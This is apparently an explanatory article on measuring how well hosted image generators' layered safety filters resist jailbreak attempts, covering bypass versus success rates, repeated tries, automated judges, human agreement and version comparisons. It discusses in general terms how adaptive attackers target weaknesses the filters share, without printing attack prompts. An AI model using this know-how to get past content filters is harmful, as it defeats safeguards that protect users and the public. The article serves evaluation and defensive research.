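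Safe completion seems to overlap with the filters mostly at the prompt layer. Between instant mode and thinking mode, violative images whose prompts the prompt layer would have stopped fell from 17.0% to 3.2% of all attempts, a drop of 81%. Those whose prompts it would have let through fell only from 5.0% to 3.5%, a drop of 30%. The obvious explanation is that safe completion and the prompt layer both depend on spotting the problem in the text, so they miss many of the same requests. The comparison is rough, because 6,944 is not a multiple of 3,112 and OpenAI doesn't say which prompts it ran more often.

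The image layer checks the image instead of the text, and the same comparison suggests less overlap there. Policy-violating images that it would have caught fell by 73%, and those it would have missed fell by 45%. A service that already has several text checks may therefore gain more from a better image filter than from another text check.

### When the attacker can adapt

The layers could look nearly independent across the whole test and still tend to miss the same images within particular kinds of content. Suppose a test has 100 violative images of one kind and 100 of another. The prompt layer misses 10 of the first kind and 40 of the second, and the image layer misses 40 and 10. Each layer misses 25% overall, so if they were independent, 12 or 13 images would escape both. If 12 do, the layers look independent. But if they were independent within each kind, only 4 images of each kind would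 escape both, or 8 in total, so the layers fail together 50% more often than expected. OpenAI doesn't break down its results by both layer and category, so nobody outside the company can check for this.

The grader may also have missed some of the same harmful images as the image layer. Images that the grader wrongly passed as harmless are not counted in the 685 or the 464, so if the image layer tends to make the same mistakes, its true recall is lower than the table suggests.

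The most important limit is that OpenAI wrote the prompts in advance, so the calculation describes only how the layers treat a fixed set of requests. A determined user can learn from each refusal and change the next request, and needs to find only one that all the layers miss. The 27 and 58 undetected images show that such requests existed.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Transstratal Adversarial Attack* that existing attacks can defeat a single layer but are largely ineffective against several together. They also report that the layers share weaknesses an attack can target. Multiplying the layers' miss rates therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how often prompts written without regard to the filters get through, but the estimate is too low for attacks aimed at the shared weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges in its card for Images 2.5 that its findings apply to "a fixed adversarial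 test set". The card no longer breaks the results down by layer, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for the newer version.

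## How is resistance tested and expressed as a number?

The same image model can look well guarded in one test and almost unguarded in another. In OpenAI's own test of Images 2.0 in instant mode, 0.9% of the images violated policy and would have got past the filters. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT Image 2, apparently the same model under its API name, on their benchmark of images that are harmful because of what they enable. The model refused 5.38% of the requests. Of the images that the judges scored, 94.62% got more than 4 out of 5 for how fully they achieved the intended harm.

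These results don't contradict each other, because the two tests used different prompts, judges and definitions of harm. To interpret a success rate, a reader needs to know which prompts the testers used, which service and settings they tested, how many times they tried each prompt, who or what judged the images, and how they counted the results.

### The parts of a test

The prompts are a sample of the forbidden requests people might make, and the success rate is an estimate of how the service would treat all such requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that researchers often don't define this larger group, so it is unclear what their rates estimate. The choice of prompts can matter more than the choice of model. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* compares several prompt sets on the same eight downloadable models, using the same automated judges.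 On average, the judges rated 32.0% of the images from an older prompt set, I2P, as risky, compared with 74.1% of those from T2I-RiskyPrompt's own prompts.

A hosted service is harder to specify than a downloadable model. Besides the version, testers should record whether they used the app or the API, the model's mode, any moderation setting (a strictness level that API customers can choose), and the date.

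The judge may be a person, a classifier or a language model. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* uses a small model to check for specific elements that people listed in advance for each prompt. With these lists, the model was 91.8% accurate on risky images, compared with 71.0% with only general category definitions. Every judge makes some mistakes, which carry over into the success rate.

*UniSAFE* (2026) distinguishes between system-level refusals, where the service returns an error or nothing, and model-level refusals, where the model declines the request in writing. Testers who counted only error messages would miss the written refusals.

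*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) counted Nano Banana's "unknown" errors as refusals, because the service had no error code for blocked content. The researchers had found by hand that prompts which other services blocked produced this error. Their count would also include any other fault that produced the same code. Zhu and colleagues counted technical failures separately.

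### Bypass rate and success rate

Getting past the filters is not the same as getting a forbidden picture. Jin, Weng and colleagues, in *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark they presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, report separate rates for the two:

bypass rate = prompts that pass every filter ÷ prompts sent

success rate = prompts that pass every filter and yield a violative image ÷ prompts sent

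Every success is also a bypass, so the success rate can't exceed the bypass rate, but it can be much lower. Jin and colleagues added two filters to several downloadable models: a language model that checked the prompt and a classifier that checked the image. They used five automated methods to disguise 400 forbidden requests. The table compares two of the methods on one model, Stable Diffusion XL.

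| | Passed both filters | Violative, according to the automated judge | Violative, according to people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method with the highest bypass rate | 219 (54.75%) | 19 (4.75%) | 17 (4.25%) |
| Method with the highest success rate | 27 (6.75%) | 27 (6.75%) | 25 (6.25%) |

The two methods were about equally effective, since the difference between 19 and 27 successes in 400 could easily be chance, but the method in the top row had eight times the bypass rate of the other. Most of the 219 images that got through were harmless. Either the disguise had removed the forbidden content along with the wording that would have triggered the prompt filter, or the image filter had stopped the pictures that still showed that content. On another model, one method had a bypass rate of 51% but a success rate of 1.75%.

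A high bypass rate does not necessarily mean a filter has failed, because a good filter should let harmless pictures through. In OpenAI's test of the Sunburst model in Images 2.5, the bypass rate was about 78% but the success rate was only about 1%, because the bypass rate includes the 77.0% of prompts that ended in a safe picture. A downloadable model with no filters always has a bypass rate of 100%, whatever it draws.

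The last column of the table gives the human-verified success rate, which counts an image only if the automated judge classifies it as violative and a majority of five people agree. This removes the judge's false alarms but doesn't add violative images that the judge missed, so the human-verified rate is never higher than the automated one.

Jin and colleagues' formal definition of a successful manipulation also requires the picture to match the original forbidden request, but the success-rate formula in the supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench* omits this condition. If a tester asked for gore and got nudity, the formula would count that as a success.

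### Tries and denominators

Image generators are partly random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless image on one try and a violative one on the next. Suppose each image has a probability p of being violative and the tries are independent. The probability that at least one of K tries succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a prompt has a p = 1% chance of getting past the filter on each independent try, the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. A tester who counts a prompt as successful when any of three tries works will therefore report about three times the rate of one who counts single images, for the same service. The rate rises to 9.6% with ten tries and 39.5% with 50.

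Published comparisons sometimes mix the two ways of counting. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two methods of manipulating a chatbot. The higher figure effectively counted a request as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the lower one used a single answer per request. A method with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

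*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) gives formulas for both. For N prompts and K images per prompt, they are:

per-image rate = violative images ÷ (N × K)

per-prompt rate = prompts with at least one violative image ÷ N

When a prompt counts as risky if any of its K images is risky, the per-prompt rate is between one and K times the per-image rate. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* counts this way with two images per prompt, so its figure of 92.3% for Stable Diffusion 3 could mean that anywhere from 46% to 92% of the images were risky.

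The formula 1 − (1 − p)^K converts between the per-image rate p and the per-prompt rate over K tries only if every prompt has the same chance of success. For example, suppose each of 100 prompts works 1% of the time on one service, while on a second service one prompt always works and the other 99 never do. Both services have a per-image rate of 1%, but with 50 tries per prompt, the expected per-prompt rate is 39.5% for the first and 1% for the second.

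Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect on Llama 2, a downloadable chatbot. As they raised the chatbot's randomness setting, the success rate for single tries stayed at about 20% over most of the range. The rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

A fair control also gives the plain request as many tries as the manipulated one. An earlier study tested 17 manipulation methods on Llama 2, with about 50 tries per request, and the best method succeeded on 88% of requests. Plain requests succeeded 31% of the time, but they got only one try each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, at a high randomness setting, and 83% succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repetition alone may account for much of the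 apparent effect of the manipulation. The same could happen with image generators, particularly when the filters include a language model that gives varying answers.

Testers may also divide the number of misses by the number of violative images instead of the number of attempts. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the filters missed 3.9% of violative images in instant mode and 12.5% in thinking mode, so thinking mode looks about three times worse. As a share of all images generated, the misses were 0.9% in instant mode and 0.8% in thinking mode, so thinking mode looks slightly better. The first measure shows how well the filters catch violative images, while the second is closer to what a user would experience.

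### Two benchmarks and a labeling problem

A benchmark is a published set of test material with rules for scoring, so that different researchers can get comparable results. *JailbreakDiffBench* contains 3,750 forbidden prompts in nine categories, 2,000 prompts that earlier researchers had manipulated, and 10,000 harmless prompts for measuring false alarms. Five people labeled the material and settled disagreements by majority vote, or by discussion if there was no majority.

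I2P is a widely used set of 4,703 prompts that its creators collected from a website and presented as potentially harmful. In the relabeling, people judged 36.3% of these prompts to be safe or irrelevant. They put another 35.1% under copyright infringement, a category that the original labels don't include. The share labeled as sexual content fell from 17.7% to 2.6%, and the share labeled as harassment fell from 13.3% to 0.1%.

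Harmless prompts make the bypass rate too high and the success rate too low. A filter that blocked every forbidden prompt in I2P and no harmless ones would still have a bypass rate of 36%. If 10% of the forbidden prompts succeeded and none of the harmless ones did, the success rate for the whole set would be only 6.4%.

The new labels describe the text of the prompts, and a prompt that sounds harmless can still produce an image that violates policy. Automated judges flagged about a third of the images from I2P prompts. I2P may therefore still be useful for studying unwanted images that people get by accident, but it is a poor test of whether a filter stops forbidden requests.

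Chatbot research has the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues reused a set of 160 requests, ten of which were supposed to break rules on political activity. They judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven, and would clearly be allowed in two. The earlier study had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for two OpenAI models.

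*T2I-RiskyPrompt*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, has 6,432 prompts in six categories: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and politically sensitive content. These are split into 14 subcategories, such as logos and cartoon characters under copyright. The researchers based the categories on the policies of seven companies and platforms, including OpenAI's for DALL·E 3 and Google's.

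The researchers began with 12,251 prompts, had language models rewrite them more clearly, and removed near-duplicates. They then ran the prompts through two downloadable models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and discarded any prompts that did not produce the intended content. A harmless result from a remaining prompt is therefore less likely to mean that the prompt was too confusing to draw.

But the same selection inflates the results for the two models the researchers used to make it. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest overall rate of the eight models tested, perhaps partly because of the selection. The selection also excludes requests that only a stronger generator could draw, such as a detailed and accurate diagram, and these requests matter more for current hosted services.

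Neither *JailbreakDiffBench* nor *T2I-RiskyPrompt* has published results for a hosted image generator. *JailbreakDiffBench* reports manipulation results for seven downloadable models and leaves closed models for future work. It also tests moderation tools from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, but these are not necessarily the filters inside the companies' own image services. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* covers eight downloadable models. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark does cover hosted services, including four Nano Banana models and two from OpenAI, but they designed it to test a neglected kind of harm, not to compare plain requests with disguised ones.

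### Fixed sets, red teams and adaptive tests

A fixed prompt set is the best tool for comparing versions, because only the service changes. OpenAI sent the same prompts to Images 2.0 and both Images 2.5 models, then compared the outcomes with McNemar's test. This test uses only the prompts on which two versions gave different results, so it can usually detect smaller differences than a comparison of separate prompt sets.

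A filter can do well on a fixed set of prompts without being robust. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* built a keyword list from its own prompts, and the list recognized 92.9% of them. When an automated method disguised the prompts' vocabulary, the same list let many of them through. A company that tunes its filters to a public benchmark could get a similarly misleading result, even unintentionally.

Companies and research groups ask expert red teams to look for failures. These experts can notice problems that nobody thought to put in a prompt set, and they can judge pictures that require specialist knowledge, such as the infographics that a bioweapons expert reviewed for OpenAI. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of work an "existence proof" because one image that violates policy proves that a failure is possible. It doesn't show how common the failure is, since red teamers choose where to look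 and usually spend more time where they have already found something. Researchers can later turn the red team's findings into a fixed prompt set, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o image generation.

Automated adaptive testing uses software that changes its requests in response to earlier results. It measures how much protection remains when an attacker can learn from refusals, which a fixed set of prompts or a small team of testers can't do on a large scale. The result depends on the software and the number of attempts, so although a high success rate shows that the filters are weak, a low one may only mean that the software was weak or stopped too early. The cost of each attempt and the risk of losing the account probably keep adaptive tests smaller on hosted services than on downloadable models.

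### Material that testers may not generate

Outside researchers can't use any of these methods for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), even attempting to generate it is illegal in the United States and several other jurisdictions, regardless of intent or success. That probably rules out measuring even a refusal rate, since sending the request could count as an attempt. OpenAI states in its card for Images 2.5 that it runs multiple evaluation stacks for high-risk categories involving minors, but it publishes no separate results for them.

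In July 2026, MIT announced a way to test models without generating images. Suriyakumar and colleagues feed random noise into a customized model, record the resulting internal values, and use a classifier to decide whether someone adapted the model to make CSAM. The method identified such models with 100% accuracy, according to Zewe's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*.

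The method is for small add-ons that people use to customize downloadable models. It requires the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Gemini. It also shows what someone has adapted a model to draw, not whether a service's filters would stop the picture. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a simpler check that reads an add-on's weights without running the model, but it has the same limits.

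The UK government has tried to make some direct testing lawful, arguing in a policy paper that developers otherwise can't identify when their safeguards fail. It proposed letting ministers make regulations that give authorized testers a legal defense. Home Office minister Hanson (2025) listed the material concerned as CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments for Lords*. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page, but under the proposal testers would have no defense until ministers made the regulations.

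## How far can published success rates be trusted?

Most published success rates for attacks on image generators come from automated judges, because few research groups can afford to pay people to check thousands of pictures. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these judges with human labels on images from hosted services. The judges that earlier papers used often missed most of the nudity or flagged nearly everything. When *RISE* re-ran earlier manipulation methods and scored the results more strictly, most success rates fell to or near zero.

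The authors work for White Circle, a company that sells AI security software, and they propose their own testing method to replace the ones they criticize. They make a strong case against the judges, but a weaker one about how often the earlier methods really worked.

### Missed violations and false alarms

Annotators from the author team labeled about 1,300 images as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only the explicit ones counted as violative. The table shows how five judges performed on nudity. The annotators found explicit violations in 21 of the 64 images from GPT-Image-2 and in 22 of the 87 from Nano Banana 2.

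| Judge | GPT-Image-2: precision | GPT-Image-2: recall | Nano Banana 2: precision | Nano Banana 2: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the researchers' criteria | 68% | 71% | 56% | 91% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 63% | 57% | 28% | 77% |
| InternVL2 | 33% | 95% | 29% | 95% |
| NudeNet | 71% | 24% | 17% | 5% |
| Q16-CLIP | 80% | 19% | 22% | 9% |

NudeNet, a small network that detects nudity, missed most violations. Judging by the reported percentages, it found 5 of the 21 violations on GPT-Image-2 and 1 of the 22 on Nano Banana 2. The paper's introduction gives NudeNet's recall as 4–8% on well-guarded services, but the paper's tables range from 5% to 24%. A tester who relied on NudeNet would overestimate a service's safety.

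InternVL2, a downloadable model that answers questions about pictures, made the opposite error. It caught nearly every violation because it flagged about 60 of the 64 GPT-Image-2 images. Of the images it flagged, 33% were violations, the same share as in the whole set, so a flag from InternVL2 carried almost no information.

Training data may explain some of the classifiers' errors. *UnsafeBench* (2024) notes that common image classifiers were trained mostly on real photographs, so it is unclear how well they work on generated images. Selection probably matters too, because a hosted service's own image filter will already have removed many of the images that are easy for any classifier to judge.

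Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, did best overall, but about a third of its flags on GPT-Image-2 were wrong, as were nearly half of its flags on Nano Banana 2. These figures are also imprecise. On GPT-Image-2, 15 of 22 flags were correct (68%), which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 84%.

The comparison also favored Gemini. The researchers wrote detailed criteria for it, revised them after looking at its mistakes, and chose its threshold using human labels, while the other judges kept the thresholds from earlier papers. That is a fair way to check the earlier papers' measurements, but a retuned NudeNet might have done better. The researchers also deliberately included more images that Gemini had scored highly in the main set of nudity images. This probably raised its measured recall, because a random sample would contain more of the violations that Gemini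 scored low.

### From judge errors to a wrong success rate

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how these errors affect a success rate when testers make one attempt per request:

expected measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

As filters improve, false alarms make up a larger share of the successes a judge counts. Suppose a judge has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate (the share of harmless images it flags) of 5%. On a weakly guarded service with a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate would be 47.5%, which is nearly right. On a well-guarded service with a true rate of 1%, the measured rate would be almost 6%, and about 85% of the apparent successes would be false alarms.

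A judge can also make different errors on different services. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. In the table above, CLIP-NSFW would even reverse the order of the two services. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 70% of the Nano Banana 2 images and 30% of the GPT-Image-2 images, whereas people found violations in 25% and 33%. (The images were not a random sample, so none of these figures is an estimate of either service's true rate.)

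The threshold matters as much as the choice of judge. Gemini scores each image from 0 to 1, and Kharlapenko and colleagues tried several thresholds on 582 sexual-content images, 37% of which people had labeled explicit.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Share flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 94% | about 60% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 84% | about 44% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 39% | about 15% |

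One judge could put the success rate for the same images anywhere from 15% to 60%. Some judges also refused to score images, including GPT-4.1, which refused 242 of the 582. A tester who counted those refusals as harmless results would get a success rate that was far too low.

Researchers have found the same problem with chatbots. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four automated judges on 596 chatbot responses that people had labeled. The precision and recall figures imply that people found about 45% of the responses harmful, while the judges would have reported 53%, 36%, 8% and 3%. The highest figure came from a classifier built for the task, and the others came from small language models given brief instructions, so better models or instructions might have narrowed the gap.

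*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human labels of chatbot responses, found that automated judges' false alarms especially inflate the success rates of methods that make many attempts. With thousands of responses to choose from, such a method will eventually find one that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. The paper also reports that judges often did little better than chance. But people labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that are easiest to classify.

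A simple correction is to multiply the measured rate by the judge's precision. If the measured rate is 20% and the precision is 50%, the corrected rate is 10%. This removes false alarms but doesn't add the violations the judge missed. Dividing by recall would add them, but only if the labeled sample resembled the images in the test. Gao recommends the precision correction for judges that flag too much and cautions that it does not fix low recall. Kharlapenko and colleagues use the precision correction for most of their results on content other than nudity.

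### How far people agree

Human labels are the standard for all these comparisons, but people disagree as well. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's version is for two people, and Fleiss' version is for more than two.

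In *Reading Scene States* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, three people judged whether each of 50 responses was harmful, and any two of them agreed on 90% to 94%. By majority vote, 80% of the responses were harmful. Two people who each gave that label to a random 80% of the responses would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). With an observed agreement of 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = 0.75, the figure the study reports.

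An automated judge can agree closely with people and still give an inaccurate success rate. In the same study, the automated judge matched the human majority on 46 of the 50 responses, but its success rate was 72%, compared with the majority's 80%. All four of its errors must therefore have been successful attacks that it counted as failures.

Kharlapenko and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 to 0.57 for annotator agreement on nudity, depending on the service. Agreement on other DALL·E 3 content was lower, at 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. If annotators had used the three labels equally often, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two of them gave the same label to about 67% of images, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean about 49%.

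Other studies found much closer agreement. Giakoumoglou and colleagues' figure was 0.85 for both sexual content and violence. Leng and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.786 for two people who sorted 400 generated images into safe and unsafe. Both groups used images from downloadable models, which probably included more obvious cases. The White Circle annotators had to separate borderline from explicit violations in images that had mostly passed a commercial filter, and they received no detailed rubric or examples.

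Low agreement among human labelers limits how well any judge can appear to perform. Gemini's precision was between 47% and 53% on the four kinds of non-sexual content, which the researchers attribute partly to ambiguous labels rather than to the judge. An image of red liquid, for example, might be violent or innocent depending on the objects around it. When three people disagree about such an image, their majority vote provides a label to score the judge against but doesn't establish whether the image is violent.

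Agreement within a small team is also weak evidence that other people would agree. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected ratings of generated images from people in different demographic groups. Black raters' judgments of bias were closer to ratings based on a written policy, and Latinx raters disagreed more among themselves about explicit content. Annotators from one company could agree with each other about which images are unsafe and still disagree with the public or OpenAI's reviewers.

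Kappa can also be misleading when nearly every item deserves the same label. In one of Gao's checks, two people agreed on 75 of 80 responses, but almost all the responses were harmful, so they would have agreed on most of them by chance. Gao therefore reported the raw agreement and called kappa uninformative. The same problem can arise with well-guarded services, where almost all the images in a random sample would be harmless.

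### Earlier success rates, judged again

Two recent papers reported success rates of 31% and 86% on DALL·E 3. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to reproduce both methods, along with a third adapted from chatbot testing. They scored each method's output first with the kind of judge normally used for that method, then with Gemini and their own criteria.

| Method | Tested on | Success by the usual judge | Success by the calibrated judge |
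|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from chatbot testing | Downloadable model with a lenient filter | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of the method reported at 86% | Downloadable model with a lenient filter | 55 of 75 prompts (73%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| Method reported at 31% | DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 of 990 images (0.3%) |

The drop in the last row looks larger than it was, because the first figure is based on prompts and the second on images. The method made 30 attempts for each of 33 starting prompts. The three violative images came from at most three of those prompts, so the share of prompts that succeeded fell from 52% to at most 9%.

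NudeNet was the usual detector in that row. It missed most violations in the labeled set, but here it greatly overstated success. With 30 attempts per prompt, a false-alarm rate of only 2.4% per image would by itself make 52% of prompts appear successful. The method also used NudeNet's scores as feedback, so it could learn to produce harmless pictures that NudeNet misclassified as nudity.

Part of the low result is therefore due to a poor training signal. With feedback from the calibrated judge instead, 1.7% of the method's images succeeded. Even that low rate would mean that about 40% of prompts succeed at least once in 30 attempts, if the successes were spread evenly over the prompts. Some of those images would be false alarms too, since Gemini's precision for nudity on DALL·E 3 was 67%.

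The researchers also reproduced three other methods. The methods' published success rates on downloadable models were 96% to 100%, and the reproductions reached 92% to 100%. On DALL·E 3, all three scored 0%, both by their usual judges and by human review.

Another check used 2,048 prompts that an earlier group had developed against a downloadable model and released. Gemini flagged images from 0.8% of them on DALL·E 3, and none worked on GPT-Image-2. These were the original prompts, so reproduction errors can't explain these low rates. But they were developed for a different model, so the result shows how poorly old prompts carry over, not how well the method would work if aimed at a hosted service.

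### Why the rates fell

The table is the best evidence that bad judges inflated success rates. The researchers scored the same images twice, so filter updates and poor reproductions can't explain the drop from 55 prompts to 5. Some of the drop may come from a stricter definition, though, because the calibrated criteria exclude borderline images, which another group might reasonably count as violations.

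Three methods scored 0% on DALL·E 3 even by their usual judges, so bad judges can't explain those results. Earlier studies had reported double-digit success rates there for two of the three. OpenAI probably strengthened the filters after those studies, and the paper's experiment with a stricter moderation setting shows that such a change can be enough to reduce a method's success rate to zero. But the researchers had no record of the filters before and after, so they could only infer an update from the failures.

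The researchers may also have reproduced the methods imperfectly. For two of those three methods, they had to substitute their own language model because the original ones now refuse the task. The close match on downloadable models suggests that the programs worked, but the substitute may have been less effective on a commercial service. They call their reproductions "best effort" and say that some of the original methods depended on private data or carefully chosen prompts.

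This matters most for the 86% figure. Its team had released no usable code or data, so Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote an imitation from the published description. The comparison in the table used a downloadable model, not DALL·E 3. It also covered only nudity, whereas the original test covered seven kinds of content, with 20 attempts at each. In the White Circle tests, some of the other kinds were much easier to obtain from DALL·E 3 than nudity, so part of the 86% may have been real.

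However, the original judge was very weak. It combined several detectors and counted an image as unsafe if any one of them flagged it. If five detectors each had a false-alarm rate of 10% and erred independently, 41% of harmless images would count as unsafe. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested a version of this combination on 433 non-sexual images from DALL·E 3, and only 24% of the images it flagged contained explicit violations, according to human reviewers. The reviewers had found such violations in 20% of all 433 images, so the combination did little better than picking images at random.

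The 86% is therefore not a credible estimate of how often DALL·E 3 produced policy-violating images, but nobody has shown what the correct figure was. The evidence against the 31% figure is more direct, because the researchers ran the original program on DALL·E 3. But they did not have the ten hand-picked prompts behind the 31%, and had to choose others from the material the original team had released.

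The researchers' commercial interests could have influenced these comparisons. White Circle sells software that checks the inputs and outputs of its customers' AI models, and it has raised $11 million, according to Fortune's *White Circle raises 11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (2026). It also advertises stress tests whose results customers can turn into filters. The company benefits if hosted services look vulnerable and competing tests look unreliable. The researchers also labeled the images themselves, and a strict line between borderline and explicit images lowers the scores of rival methods.

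The same strict standard lowered the scores of White Circle's own method, whose success rate for nudity on DALL·E 3 fell by almost half after human review. Other researchers have also found large differences between judges. Leng and colleagues tested three image classifiers against human labels on 400 images and found that they matched the labels 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the time. The finding that common judges are unreliable therefore has support beyond White Circle, but the size of the drop for each earlier method still depends on White Circle's results.

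Outsiders will have difficulty checking those drops. Kharlapenko and colleagues plan to release their criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury, but to prevent misuse they are withholding the violating images, the prompts, and the criteria for hate and suicide. This is reasonable, but nobody else can relabel the images as a result. Other researchers can no longer repeat the tests on DALL·E 3 through the API, because OpenAI shut down access on 12 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. OpenAI plans to withdraw GPT-Image-2 from the API on 10 February 2027.

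## Do newer versions resist manipulation better?

In the best-controlled comparison published so far, the newer models let through slightly fewer policy-violating images than the older one, but the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 and the two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, with the same adversarial prompts.

| Outcome | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
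| Safe picture | 75.2% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| Blocked | 23.1% | 21.9% | 19.2% |
| Violative image reached the user | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Share of violative images that the filters missed (calculated) | 6.6% | 4.7% | 6.8% |

(The last row assumes that every block stopped a violative image, which is how OpenAI labels the blocks.)

Sunburst's rate of violative images was about a third lower than that of Images 2.0, and Flare's was about a seventh lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, overall or in any of the nine policy areas OpenAI lists. Sunburst did better than Images 2.0 in seven of those areas, equally well in one and worse in one, so the improvement was not limited to one kind of content.

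The overall changes in the first two rows were significant. Both new models produced safe images for more of the adversarial prompts, which left fewer violative images for the filters to block. Flare's filters missed about the same share of violative images as the filters around Images 2.0, so Flare's lower overall rate seems to come from the model producing fewer of them. Sunburst seems to have gained both from producing fewer violative images and from filters that missed a smaller share of them.

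OpenAI did not correct these results for the 60 comparisons it made (three outcomes for each of two new models, in nine policy areas and in total). At the usual 5% threshold, about three would look significant by chance. Twelve looked significant, but they come in pairs because a prompt that is no longer blocked usually produces a safe picture.

### How the exact McNemar test works

McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the two versions gave different results, because the others give no information about which version is better. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the older version failed, and c the number on which only the newer version failed. If the versions were equally good, each of these b + c prompts would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a coin toss. The exact form of the test calculates how often fair coins would give a split at least as uneven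 as the real one:

p = 2 × the probability of at least max(b, c) heads in b + c tosses

Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

OpenAI published percentages without counts, but for sexual content the counts can be worked out. Images 2.0 let through 2.07% and Sunburst 0.52%, and all the percentages for this policy area fit a set of 193 prompts. That would make four violative images for Images 2.0 and one for Sunburst. The result of the test depends on whether Sunburst's one failure was on a prompt that had also defeated Images 2.0:

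- If it was, b = 3 and c = 0, and p = 2 × 1/8 = 0.25.
- If it was on a different prompt, b = 4 and c = 1, and p = 2 × 6/32 = 0.375.

Neither result is close to significance. The fourfold drop is a difference of three images, from four failures to one. Even a perfect score for Sunburst would have given p = 2 × 1/16 = 0.125. Images 2.0 would have had to fail on at least six prompts for a perfect score by Sunburst to be significant.

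The overall percentages fit several sizes of prompt set, including 3,112, the number of prompts in OpenAI's earlier test of Images 2.0. With that many prompts, the counts would be 51 violative images for Images 2.0, 34 for Sunburst and 44 for Flare. Sunburst's true rate could then be anywhere from the same as that of Images 2.0 to less than half of it. OpenAI would need roughly 7,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 1.64% to 1.09%.

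If those counts are right, the two versions must also have failed on mostly different prompts. If Sunburst had failed only on prompts where Images 2.0 also failed, Images 2.0 alone would have failed on 17 prompts (b = 17) and Sunburst alone on none (c = 0), and the test would have given a very small p-value. The difference could be non-significant only if at least 26 of Sunburst's 34 failures were on prompts that Images 2.0 handled safely.

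The update did not necessarily create 26 new weaknesses. Image generators are partly random, so a single version tested twice would also fail on somewhat different prompts. To distinguish new weaknesses from chance, OpenAI would have to run each prompt many times on both versions and publish the results for each prompt.

### Why figures from different cards don't form a series

OpenAI has published success rates, or figures from which they can be calculated, for several versions since March 2025. Inferring a trend from these rates could be misleading.

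| Version | Test | Violative outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation | Conversations from outside testers (2025) | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o image generation | Conversations written by software (2025) | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o image generation | Prompts based on real-world scenarios (2025) | 6.8% |
| Images 2.0, instant mode | Adversarial prompts (April 2026) | 0.87% |
| Images 2.0, thinking mode | Adversarial prompts (April 2026) | 0.84% |
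| Images 2.0 | Adversarial prompts (September 2026) | 1.64% |
| Sunburst | Adversarial prompts (September 2026) | 1.09% |
| Flare | Adversarial prompts (September 2026) | 1.41% |

The rows for Images 2.0 show why headline figures from different cards can't be compared. In April, OpenAI reported that 27 of 3,112 images made in instant mode (0.87%) violated its policies and would have escaped the filters. In September, it reported a rate nearly twice as high for the same product. Comparing the headline figures in the two cards would make Sunburst, at 1.09%, look a quarter worse than Images 2.0, but it did a third better when both were tested on the same prompts.

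OpenAI does not explain the gap, and chance is unlikely to account for it if both tests used around 3,000 prompts. Most of the gap comes from the filters, which missed 3.9% of violative images in April and 6.6% in September. The share of attempts that produced violative images before filtering was similar in both tests, at 22.0% in April and 24.7% in September.

The prompts may have been harder for the filters in September, the filters may have changed since April, or the grader may have been stricter. In April, OpenAI counted an image as a violation based on the consensus of ten automated judgments. Its September card does not describe the grader in that detail or give the mode in which OpenAI ran Images 2.0.

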